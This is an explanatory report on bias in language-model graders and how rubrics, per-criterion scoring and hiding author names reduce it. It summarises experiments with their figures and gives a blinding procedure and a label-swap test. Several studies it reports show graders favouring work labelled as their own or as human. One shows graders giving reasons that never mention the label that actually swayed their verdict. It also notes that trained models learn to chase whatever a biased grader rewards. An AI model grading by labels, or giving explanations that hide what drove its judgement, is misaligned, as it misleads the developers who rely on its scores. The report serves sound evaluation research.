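# Reducing bias in language-model graders with explicit rubrics and by hiding which model wrote the answer

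## How language models grade answers, and where bias enters

A language-model grader is a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that scores or compares answers, usually those of other language models. Research papers also call it a judge, an autograder or an "LLM-as-a-judge". Companies and researchers use graders to rank models, monitor products and produce the reward signal that new models learn from. The grades track quality fairly well, but they also vary with things that nobody asked the grader to assess, such as the order of the answers, their length, their tone and the name of the model that wrote them. Researchers have proposed three changes to the grader's instructions to reduce this bias: adding a written list of criteria, asking for a separate score for each quality, and hiding which model wrote each answer.

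### Why models grade models

A program can mark a multiple-choice test against an answer key, but no key exists for a travel blog post or an explanation of interest rates that a five-year-old could follow. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference text, so a good answer in different words scores badly. People can judge open-ended answers, but this is slow and expensive.

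Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of language models as graders in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, had six models answer them, and collected about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, voted on the same pairs. When GPT-4 and a human both picked a winner, they agreed 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two humans.

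The 85% figure excludes ties. If ties are counted, and GPT-4's verdict is treated as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the answers, GPT-4 agrees with humans 66% of the time and humans agree with each other 63% of the time. Random voting would produce 33% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). Here p_o is the share of verdicts on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone. Kappa is roughly 0.49 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for the humans, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Newer models score about the same. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders in March and April 2026 and found kappas between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench. The same graders ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, a benchmark whose answers are objectively right or wrong, so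 differences in human taste probably account for much of the limit on MT-Bench agreement.

Even so, graders have spread quickly. For *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), Yang, Feldhus and colleagues extracted the evaluation methods from 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used a grader. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked a grader against human judgement.

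The other large use of graders is training. OpenAI's developer guide describes reinforcement fine-tuning, in which one model grades the outputs of another and the second learns from the grades. *DR Tulu* (2025), a project on models that search the web and write long reports, computes its training reward by having a grader award 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of several weighted criteria. In *SIGMA* (2026), the model under training grades its own answers. A biased grader does more damage in training than in a benchmark, where it puts some models in the wrong order. The model being trained learns whatever earns a high grade, so if a cheerful opening raises the grade, training will produce more cheerful openings.

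### The grader prompt and three ways to grade

The grader prompt contains all the information a grader receives about its task. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, write it as P = (I, Q, R), where I is the instruction, Q is the question and R is the response or responses to grade. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of documentation guidelines for people who use graders, divides the prompt further. The instruction may assign a role, name and define the criteria, show examples of good grading, supply a reference answer, and specify the form of the verdict. Each part of the prompt can let something other than the quality of a response affect the verdict.

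The question, answers and verdicts in the example below are invented. A user asks, "Can I mix bleach and vinegar to clean my shower?" Answer A reads: "No. Together they release chlorine gas, which can damage your lungs. Use one, rinse it off, and open a window." Answer B reads: "What a great question, and well done for tackling the shower! Bleach and vinegar are both wonderful cleaners, each with its own strengths. Many people prefer to use them separately, because the smell of the two together can be rather strong. Happy cleaning!"

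| Format | What the grader receives | What it might return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct scoring | The question and one answer, with a fresh call for the other | A: 7 out of 10; B: 8 out of 10 |
| Pairwise comparison | The question and both answers | "A is better", "B is better" or a tie |
| Rubric grading | The question, one answer and four criteria: tells the user not to mix the two; names the toxic gas; uses 30 words or fewer; has a friendly tone | A: met, met, met, unmet; B: unmet, unmet, unmet, met |

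Direct scoring (also called "pointwise" or "single-answer" grading) takes few grader calls and gives developers a number they can average or use as a reward. But B's score of 8 doesn't show whether friendliness made up for the missing warning. Zheng and colleagues add that such scores may miss small differences between two answers and may drift when the grader model changes. Pairwise comparison needs no absolute scale but takes more calls, since six models make 15 pairs per question and twenty make 190. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of graders on students' mathematics, pairwise comparison is used mainly to collect preferences for training, while direct scoring is used where somebody needs a calibrated mark, as in educational feedback.

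A rubric is a written list of criteria or score descriptions that the grader must apply. The four criteria in the table are pass-or-fail, a format popularized by HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical answers. Other rubrics describe each level of a scale, say from 1 to 5, and the grader picks the description that fits best. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric grading, turns pass-or-fail verdicts into a grade by adding the weights of the criteria met and dividing by the total positive weight. Criteria with negative weights act as penalties. If the warning has a weight of 5, the name of the gas 3, and length and tone 1 each, answer A earns 9/10 and answer B 1/10. The weights make explicit how much friendliness counts relative to safety, which direct scoring leaves to the grader.

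### Bias, random error and deserved preference

A grader is biased when its grade shifts because of something other than the quality it is meant to judge. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes bias as systematic tendencies that pull an assessment away from an objective standard. Two other things can be mistaken for bias.

A language model's grades can contain both random error and bias. A model can return different verdicts on the same prompt, and averaging over many runs shrinks that random error but does not reduce bias. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, repeated its own verdicts almost perfectly, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992. Yet it favored one position about 69% of the time, even though every pair of answers appeared in both orders and an unbiased grader would have chosen each position equally often. The graders ran at temperature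 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so high repeatability was largely expected and is poor evidence that a grader is sound.

A correct preference for better work can also look like bias. Longer answers often contain more useful material, and a strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. To separate bias from merit, the experimenter has to keep quality constant and change one irrelevant feature. Ye and colleagues do this by having another model edit an answer, for instance by padding it or adding an invented book citation, and comparing the verdicts before and after. They also run the unedited prompt a second time. If 90% of verdicts stay the same after the edit and 90% stay the same after a plain rerun, the edit had no effect beyond the usual noise.

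Lai and colleagues applied the same idea to answers whose correctness is known. They rewrote the worse answer in each pair to add a feature suspected of biasing the grader, changing its content as little as possible, and counted how often the grader then chose it. Across seven open models, the average error rate on JudgeBench rose by 6.9 percentage points. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the larger ones in the same family showed fewer of these weaknesses.

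Four biases matter most in this report. Position bias is a preference for an answer, or for a score option in a rubric, because of where it appears in the prompt. Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers regardless of what the extra text adds. Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score its own answers higher than other models' answers of equal quality. The halo effect, a term from research on human ratings, occurs when one impression of an answer pushes its scores on several different qualities in the same direction. For example, a grader might give an answer a higher safety score because its tone is warm.

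Zheng and colleagues measured the first three biases in models from 2023. To test for position bias, they generated two similar answers to each question with the same model and swapped their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so 24% of the time. To test for length bias, they took 23 answers containing a numbered list and inserted a rephrased copy of the list, which added words but no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the longer version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often under its own grading than under human grading, and Claude-v1's about 25% more often, but GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and the graders also favoured some other models. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data could not establish whether the models had a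 self-preference bias.

Some of this has since improved. Norman and colleagues measured how far the verdicts of 21 graders departed from an even split between positions. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a much newer model than either, had a gap of 0.083. The correlation between verdicts and differences in length stayed below 0.011 for every grader. The length result is encouraging, but it comes from a single prompt template, and a plain correlation cannot distinguish padding from substance, whereas the repeated-list test can.

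### How the three measures are supposed to work

Instructing a grader to avoid bias did not eliminate bias in tests by Zheng and colleagues. Their default pairwise prompt told the grader to avoid position biases, to disregard length and not to favour "certain names of the assistants". GPT-4 still changed its verdict in about a third of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, and Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer was labelled "Assistant A". Rubrics, separate scores and blinding instead change what the grader has to decide or what information it has.

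A rubric defines what the grader should reward. The same default prompt asks for "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" without defining any of them, so a grader can mistake length for depth. A criterion such as "names the toxic gas" leaves much less room for that mistake. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a study of exam marking, argues that its setting differs from pairwise comparison in a way that matters for order, length and self-preference biases, because the grader assigns points against defined levels instead of comparing two answers or rating free-form quality. The argument holds for answer order, since the prompt contains only one answer. For length and self-preference, it only gives reason to hope for less bias. A vague criterion such as "is sufficiently detailed" lets length affect the score again, and even position bias can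 return in another form. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that choosing a level from a rubric amounts to answering a multiple-choice question, and that graders favour some positions in the list of options.

Separate scores are meant to stop one quality from standing in for another. Zheng and colleagues list as a limitation of their own study that it combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one score. A simple way to split them is to ask for several scores in one reply, but the grader then produces each score with the others in view, and its verdict on one criterion may change because of the others, an effect called rubric interference. Making a separate call for each criterion is stricter. In *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, the grader receives the answer and one of fifteen criteria and returns pass or fail. It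 never sees the other fourteen, so it cannot offset a failure on one with a success on another. *SIGMA* does the same in training and also instructs the grader to ignore every other quality of the answer. Rao and Callison-Burch make separate calls the default in their framework, explicitly to reduce halo effects. Separate calls add up, since three graders and fifteen criteria take 45 calls for each answer. The separation is also only partial, because the grader still reads the whole answer, including B's compliments when it is judging whether B warns the user.

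Blinding keeps the grader from knowing who wrote an answer, so the author's identity cannot affect the grade. The practice is much older than language models. In a blinded clinical trial, the people who assess patients do not know whether a patient received the drug or a placebo, so their hopes for the drug cannot affect what they record. Many journals and conferences withhold authors' names from reviewers for a similar reason. Chatbot Arena, the public voting site that Zheng and colleagues launched alongside MT-Bench, applies the idea to people who judge chatbots. Visitors put a question to two anonymous models, vote for the better answer, and learn the models' names only afterwards.

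Blinding a language-model grader means deleting from the prompt anything that states which model wrote the answer. The pairwise prompt from 2023 was already blind, since it called the authors only Assistant A and Assistant B, so visible names cannot explain the extra wins that GPT-4 and Claude-v1 gave their own answers. Blinding leaves the style and content of an answer in the prompt, and these may identify the author or simply be of a kind the grader scores highly. The benefit of blinding therefore depends first on how much a visible name changes the grade. Ye and colleagues include this effect among their twelve biases as "compassion-fade", and they test for it by replacing anonymous aliases with the names of well-known models.

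## What happens when a grader is told which model wrote the answer

*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) defines an unbiased grader as one that gives much the same verdict whether it sees a model's real name or an anonymous alias. Most graders are biased to some degree by this standard. The effect ranges from a few hundredths of a point on a ten-point scale to a reversal of which model wins.

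### Three models grade each other's blog posts

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a post of about 200 words on each of ten titles. All three models then graded all 30 posts under four conditions: with no label, with the true author's name, and with each of two sets of false names. One false set labelled ChatGPT's posts as Gemini's, Gemini's as Claude's and Claude's as ChatGPT's. The other labelled ChatGPT's posts as Claude's, Gemini's as ChatGPT's and Claude's as Gemini's. The graders voted for the best post on each title and rated every post from 0 to 10 for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

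The table gives the share of votes that each grader cast for its own posts. A grader with no preference would give each author 33%.

| Grader | No label | Its own name | Another model's name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 46.7% | 60% | 54.15% as "ChatGPT"; 18.48% as "Gemini" |
| Gemini | 45.3% | 11.32% | 51.35% as "Claude" |
| ChatGPT | 50% | 44.66% | 25.8% as "Gemini" |

The Gemini label lowered the vote in every row, including Gemini's own. Claude's support for its own posts was 28.2 points lower when they were labelled "Gemini" than when they were unlabelled, and 41.5 points lower than when they were labelled correctly. The Claude label raised the vote. When true names were shown, the share of ChatGPT's vote that went to Claude's posts rose by 11 points, while Gemini's posts fell to 1.34% of ChatGPT's vote and 0% of Claude's.

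Under the first set of false names, the 51.35% went to Gemini's posts labelled as Claude's, and the 54.15% went to Claude's posts labelled as ChatGPT's. Both graders were choosing their own work under a rival's name, so these figures don't support Saraf and colleagues' claim that graders favoured the posts they believed to be their own.

The 0–10 ratings changed much less, by at most 12 percentage points, or 1.2 points on the original scale. Informativeness ratings changed most, and conciseness ratings hardly changed. This does not prove that labels affect ratings less than votes, because when two posts are close in quality, a small change in the grader's assessment of one is enough to switch the vote.

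The exact sizes deserve little weight. Ten titles is a small sample, and the paper reports no significance tests or randomisation of the order of the posts. It claims a swing of "up to 50 percentage points", but the largest swing given in the text is the 41.5 points above. One vote on each of ten titles can only produce multiples of 10%, so a figure like 18.48% implies repeated runs or some other calculation, which the paper doesn't describe. The direction is more believable, because all three graders responded to the Claude and Gemini names in the same way.

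### A larger test on newer models

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) registered his hypotheses in advance and had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score four documents he had written without AI help, including an exam answer and part of an unfinished book. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document.md" to "Document_from_Claude.md". Each model scored each document 152 times under each of six filenames, for a total of 10,944 scores.

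The average effects were small. Compared with no name or the name Sergey, an AI name lowered the GPT grader's scores by 0.09 points out of 10 and the Gemini grader's by 0.20, but raised the Claude grader's by 0.12. The graders also did not consistently favour their own company's name over a rival's. Gemini scored answers 0.05 points higher under its own company's name, while GPT scored them 0.04 lower and Claude 0.10 lower.

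Scores for individual documents changed more than these averages suggest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher under Claude's name than under a rival's, but scored the book chapter 0.56 points lower. The largest gap between two filenames on one document was 0.85 points, which is large for a grader whose best and worst documents were 1.9 points apart. Popov then repeated the test on 90 texts written by the three companies' models. The part of the label effect that was constant across texts accounted for about 63% of the variation due to labels for GPT and Gemini, and 18% for Claude. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by subtracting a standard correction for each name.

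### Expert, human, language model, unknown

A label can also name a kind of author. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. After the two texts, the prompt attributed each one to a human author, a human expert, a large language model (LLM) or an unknown source. The experimenters then swapped the two attributions and changed nothing else.

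They measured the verdict shift, which is the change in how often the grader picked the first text. When the first story was labelled "human" and the second "LLM", GPT-4o chose the first story 78 times out of 100. With the labels swapped, it chose the same story 62 times, a shift of 16 percentage points towards the "human" label.

| Labels swapped (preferred label first) | GPT-4o, ELI5 | Gemini, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini, LitBench |
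| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human, unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human, LLM | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| LLM, unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Expert, unknown | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Marioriyad and colleagues derive the order expert, human, LLM, unknown from these results. The placement of "expert" at the top is the least certain part, because that label appeared only with GPT-4o on ELI5 and never directly against "human". Several of the other shifts are tiny. If a swap changes only four verdicts in 100, those four would all go the same way by chance one time in eight. The evidence for the order is that all twelve comparisons among human, LLM and unknown agreed with it.

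In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to six graders. On the stories, swapping the labels "human" and "LLM" shifted verdicts towards "human" by 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11 for Llama 3 70B, 16 for GPT-4o, 25 for both Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen3 235B, and 45 for Gemma 3 27B. The shifts were smaller on the factual answers, at 6 or 7 points for most graders. The label probably has more influence on stories because they offer fewer hard facts to judge by.

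Other experiments found the same preference for human authorship. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 13 models which of two passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4, better matched a literary style. The models chose GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time with no labels, 29.8% with true labels and 64.1% with the labels reversed. The gap of 34.3 points between true and reversed labels was 2.5 times the gap among 556 human participants. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, had eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rate their trust in answers to 150 health questions. All eight gave an answer a higher trust rating when it was labeled "human". Yet averaged across both labels, they rated answers by GPT-4o above answers by health professionals, so true labels would have counted against the answers they rated higher.

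*Label Over Logic?* (2026) compared how well people and language models spot fallacies in arguments and found that source labels biased the people more.

### Why reading the explanations misses the bias

Both experiments by Marioriyad and colleagues required graders to give a short reason with each verdict. In the 2025 experiment, none of the reasons mentioned the label. In the 2026 experiment, the six graders mentioned the human or LLM label in at most 2% of their reasons. Gemma mentioned it in 1.5% of its reasons on the stories, where its verdicts shifted by 45 points. The reasons referred to clarity, fluency or completeness instead.

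A developer who reads these explanations will find nothing wrong with them. Almost any answer is clearer or more complete than its rival in some respect, so a grader can produce a plausible reason for either verdict. The prompt also asked for the verdict first, so the reason, written afterward, could not have shaped it. Haverals and Martin found that graders even reversed their criteria, praising a feature under one label and faulting it under the other. A developer can see the bias only by comparing verdicts on the same texts under different labels.

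A grader's explanations can mention a label even when it barely affects the verdicts. In their 2026 experiment, Marioriyad and colleagues also labelled authors as Black or white. On ELI5, 46% of Qwen3's explanations mentioned these labels, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. When the labels gave the date of each answer, 57% of its explanations mentioned them and its verdicts still shifted by 32 points towards the newer answer, so mentioning a label did not stop the grader from using it.

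Some biases do appear in graders' explanations. Ye and colleagues found that graders openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones. An explanation can therefore confirm that a label affected the grade, but a grader's failure to mention the label is no evidence that it had no effect.

### Whether reasoning models resist labels better

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its verdict, which might help it ignore the label. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* using Qwen3 4B, a small model that can run with reasoning on or off. When they added a sentence attributing one answer to Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert, the verdict stayed the same 91.20% of the time without reasoning and 93.24% with it.

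That gain came entirely from mathematics and code tasks, where consistency rose by 10 points. With reasoning on, consistency fell by 0.8 points on ordinary chat and 2.0 points on difficult chat. The names may also have had little effect on consistency. When Jayarao and colleagues replaced them with an irrelevant sentence about one assistant's volunteer work at an animal shelter, consistency without reasoning was 89.19%, lower than with the names. Much of the inconsistency may come from the grader sampling its output at random.

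Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, attached false statements of authority to wrong answers, which tests the effect of "expert" labels more than of model names. In mathematics, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 94% to 91%, while that of DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, fell from 60% to 33%. In history, they lost 17 and 18 points respectively. A 70-billion-parameter reasoning model built on Llama 3.3 lost 32 points in history, against 17 for Llama 3.3 itself. Reasoning seems to help when the grader can work out the answer itself, which it can't do when choosing the better of two short stories.

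Reasoning can also strengthen a label's effect. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements under ten different attributions. On international politics, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 24 percentage points when the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China". It rated its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwanese independence at 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a Chinese person, reasoning that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China Principle. Agreement from OpenAI's o3-mini, also a reasoning model, fell by only 2.6 points on the same topics.

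### Self-preference or reputation

If Claude raises its grade for a text labelled "Claude", it may be favouring itself, or it may associate the name with good writing, as any other grader would. The design used by Saraf and colleagues roughly separates these explanations, because the other graders saw the same names. True labels raised Claude's vote for its own posts by 13.3 points, but they also raised ChatGPT's vote for those posts by 11 points, and Gemini added up to 21 points for text under Claude's name. Most of Claude's apparent preference for its own name could therefore be due to the name's reputation. Gemini rated text lower under its own name, which is hard to explain except by reputation.

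Another approach is to keep the names the same and tell the grader that it is a different model. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports doing this with models that assessed job candidates and technologies associated with different AI companies. The models' preferences typically moved towards the assigned identity, and never away from it. Reputation can't explain that shift, since the names being judged stayed the same, so models do favour a name when they are told it is their own.

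However, revealing names does not necessarily increase self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer doctors' clinical questions and then rank all eight answers. They measured self-preference as the average rank an answer received from the other seven graders minus the rank it received from the model that wrote it. On 200 questions, graders ranked their own answers 1.24 places higher than the other graders did when names were hidden, and 1.15 places higher when names were shown. The prompt with names hidden also told graders not to work out which model had written each answer.

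The experiment shows that hiding names did not reduce self-preference among these graders, but it can't show whether hiding names removed a reputation effect that they all shared. If every grader, including the model that wrote the answer, ranks it one place higher because of a famous name, the subtraction cancels the effect.

Using the same text under each label controls for quality, but the text's quality still limits how much a label can change the result. Gemini's unlabelled posts received only 7% to 12% of the other graders' votes, so an unfavourable label could not lower that share by much. A false label may also clash with the style of the text, and a grader might react to the mismatch. Popov avoided part of this problem by using human writing in the first experiment, so no grader could be rewarding its own style.

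### How to blind a grader

Blinding takes five steps, and most of them can be automated.

1. Give the answers neutral labels, such as "Answer 1" and "Answer 2". Labels like "baseline" and "improved" give away the expected result. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), a study of graders in cybersecurity, calling a poor strategy "optimal" raised its score by 1.68 points on average.
2. Remove names from the text itself. Models sometimes introduce themselves, name their developer or sign their work. A search for model, product and company names will find most cases, and the same placeholder should replace them in every answer. If the user asked about a particular model, the name is part of the content and has to stay.
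3. Strip the metadata. Filenames, folder paths, web addresses and fields that record the model version can all reach the grader along with the answer. Dates should go too: labelling one answer as from 2025 and the other as from 1950 shifted GPT-4o's verdicts on ELI5 by 30 points in the experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues, more than any author label did.
4. Shuffle the answers separately for each question and each grader, so that no model always comes first. Ansari and colleagues did this with a fixed random seed, which lets others reproduce the order.
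5. Keep the key outside the prompt. The key is the table that links each neutral label to its author, and a program should use it only after the grader has returned its verdicts. If the grader can open files, the key must be somewhere it has no access to.

Even after these steps, a grader may still recognise an author by style.

### The label-swap test

A developer can check whether model names affect a grader's grades before deciding how much to trust the grades it has already given. To do this, the developer takes a sample of answers from their own work and has the grader score each one several times, in a fresh call each time, changing only the label. The versions should include one with no name, one with the grader's own name, and one for each of the other models it will grade. Sun and colleagues also added a meaningless placeholder tag in the same position, which helps separate the effect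 of a name from the effect of having any label.

For direct scoring, the result is the average difference between an answer's score with a name and its score without one. For pairwise comparison, each pair needs four prompts: both assignments of the two names, each with the answers in both orders. The result is how often an answer wins under one name minus how often the same answer wins under the other. Because this is a net figure, a shift of 16 points in 100 pairs could mean that 16 verdicts changed in the same direction, or that 26 changed in one direction and 10 in the other. It therefore helps to count the changed verdicts too, and to compare that count with how many change when the identical prompt is run twice.

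The number of gradings needed to compare two labels depends on how much the grader's scores vary. Popov used a standard formula, N = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / Δ², where N is the number of gradings per label, σ is the standard deviation of the scores on one text under one label, and Δ is the smallest shift worth detecting. The constants z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 1.28 give a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real shift of that size. With σ = 0.536 and Δ = 0.1, N is about 600. Grading many different answers is better than grading a few repeatedly, because the label's effect varies so much between texts. Gemini 4 Argon scored documents attributed to "Chen" only 0.05 points below those attributed to "Sergey" on average, but this combined a bonus of 0.24 on one document with a penalty of 0.35 on another.

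The test should also deliver the text the way the real grading system does. When Popov put the exam answer directly in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored it 0.69 points higher with Claude's name on it than with no name. When the model ran inside Anthropic's software, the difference was 0.01 points. When it read the answer from an uploaded file, Claude's name lowered the score by 0.28 points.

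## Labels that say only "your own" or "another model's"

The blog-post experiment by Saraf and colleagues used real model names, which mixed self-preference with reputation. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) left the names out and labeled work only as the grader's own or another language model's. They also had the graders judge work that no model in the experiment had written, so writing style could not affect the scores.

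### Choosing story ingredients instead of writing stories

The experiment used ten models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model received a pool of 200 "narrative constraints", single sentences that describe an event, a character, a setting or a style for a story. Its task was to choose the 20 most useful for one story, and it did this 30 times, for a total of 300 selections across the ten models. The graders scored these lists of 20 sentences, and no model wrote a story.

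Two selections from the pool can differ only in which sentences they contain, because the wording of every sentence is fixed. If a grader still favours its own selections, style can't be the reason.

The design needs each model's choices to be distinctive in some other way. If all ten models chose at random, their selections would be interchangeable and the label "your own" would be meaningless. Chae and colleagues measured the overlap between selections with Jaccard similarity, the number of constraints two selections share divided by the number of distinct constraints across both. Random selections averaged 0.054, or about two shared constraints out of 20. Pairs of selections by GPT-5.5 averaged 0.405, or roughly 11 or 12 shared constraints. Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.072, barely above chance.

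A simple classifier can use these habits to guess which model made a selection. It finds the five most similar selections among the other 299 and picks the model that made most of them. It was right for 152 of the 300 selections, or 50.7%, compared with 10% by chance. It identified every selection by GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, but only four of Grok 4.3's 30 and three of Mistral's. A grader has a harder task than the classifier, because it sees one selection at a time and has no labelled examples to compare it with.

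### Without labels, no consistent bonus for own work

In the first experiment, every model graded all 300 selections three times with no label, for 9,000 gradings in total. The models used a rubric to score each selection from 1 to 7 on four qualities: originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (whether the ingredients depend on one another for their meaning) and "tellability" (whether they contain a conflict, question or stake worth telling).

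Seven of the ten graders scored their own selections higher on average than other models' selections, but only five of the ten gaps were statistically significant, and those five included both higher and lower scores for the grader's own selections. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher, GPT-5.5 0.86 higher and Claude Opus 4.7 0.51 higher. Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller open model, scored its own 0.90 lower.

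Some of these gaps may reflect real differences in quality, since nearly every grader put Kimi's selections among the best. Graders also differ in severity, and those differences can be larger than any favouritism. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research? (2026)*, three AI research agents reviewed one another's papers, and the average scores given by the strictest and most lenient reviewers differed by 2.8 points. The most lenient agent did not give its highest scores to its own papers.

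To account for both, Chae and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates a common effect while allowing for differences between groups:

score = β₀ + β_S · is_self + (1 | judge) + (1 | selector) + (1 | selection)

is_self equals 1 when the grader made the selection and 0 otherwise. The terms in brackets let the baseline vary with the grader's severity, the overall quality of the selecting model's choices, and the quality of the individual selection. The coefficient β_S is the bonus for the grader's own selections that remains after these adjustments.

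With all ten graders, β_S was +0.181 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.23), which looks like clear self-preference. The ten raw gaps also average +0.18, so the adjustments did not change the estimate. Differences in severity and quality cancel out of the overall average because every model served equally often as grader and selector.

When Chae and colleagues left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, the coefficient fell to +0.003, with an interval of −0.05 to +0.06. These two graders barely distinguished between selections, with at least 81% of their ratings on every quality falling on two adjacent scores. Neither had favoured its own work, with raw gaps of +0.04 and −0.08. They still produced a positive coefficient, probably because the regression assumes that a weak selection loses about the same number of points with every grader. A grader that gives almost everything a 5 or a 6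 does not mark down weak selections, including its own, and the missing deduction shows up in the coefficient as a bonus for own work.

Leaving out two graders after seeing their scores is open to objection, so the paper includes a second check that keeps all ten and lets the bonus differ between graders. The estimate stays at +0.181, but the interval widens to −0.08 to +0.44, which includes zero. The bonus varied between graders with a standard deviation of 0.41. The experiment therefore found no self-preference that the graders shared, but it can't rule out an average bonus of a few tenths of a point, or favouritism in some graders that harshness in others offsets. The paper's abstract also mentions a small effect in the opposite direction, for originality alone (−0.133), which is not significant in the second check either.

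Żatuchin (2026) found a similar result for ordinary text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reanalysed 21,828 choices that five older models had made between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The models shared a strong preference for text by language models, especially GPT-4. After adjusting for the general appeal of each writer's text and each chooser's general leaning towards model-written text, the analysis did not detect an extra preference for a model's own text (1.9 percentage points, with an interval of −0.8 to 4.6).

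### The same selection under two labels

For the second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections that a grader had scored almost equally in blind grading. Each pair contained one of the grader's own selections and one by another model. The two selections' average scores differed by at most 0.25 points, and their scores on each quality differed by at most one point. Each grader had 40 pairs.

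The graders then scored every selection three times under each of two labels, one selection per prompt, for a total of 4,800 gradings. One label called the selection "your own selection" and the other attributed it to "another language model". Half of the labels were therefore false. The table gives the average scores.

| True source | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
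| --- | --- | --- |
| The grader itself | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Changing the label moves the score by more than 0.4 points, while changing the true source moves it by 0.02 at most. The regression for this experiment has one term for the label, one for the true source and one for their interaction:

score = β₀ + β_L · label + β_A · actual + β_LA · (label × actual) + (1 | judge) + (1 | selection)

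The label effect β_L was +0.43, or +0.47 without the two graders that barely distinguished selections. The effect of the true source (+0.02) and the interaction (−0.01) were not significant.

The lack of an effect of true source only confirms that the experimenters had succeeded in matching the pairs to have equal scores. The lack of an interaction between label and true source is more informative, because it means that a false label shifted scores as much as a true one. An experimenter who used only true labels would have compared 4.92 with 4.48 and found an apparent self-preference of 0.44 points, almost all of it due to the label.

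A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the 1-to-7 range. This is small compared with the difference between a good and a bad selection, but nearly as large as the gap between Claude's scores for its own and other models' selections in the blind experiment. The label affected dimensionality (+0.57) and originality (+0.53) most, and tellability (+0.32) and coherence (+0.29) less. It may affect coherence less because a grader can check for contradictions between the constraints.

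### Raising own work and lowering other work

Chae and colleagues compared each labelled score with the score the same grader had given without a label, to see whether graders raise work labelled as their own or lower work labelled as someone else's. The difference between scores under the two labels can't show which of these happens. The table lists the change from the unlabelled score next to each grader's gap in the blind experiment.

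| Grader | Blind gap, own minus others' | Shift under "own" label | Shift under "another model" label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
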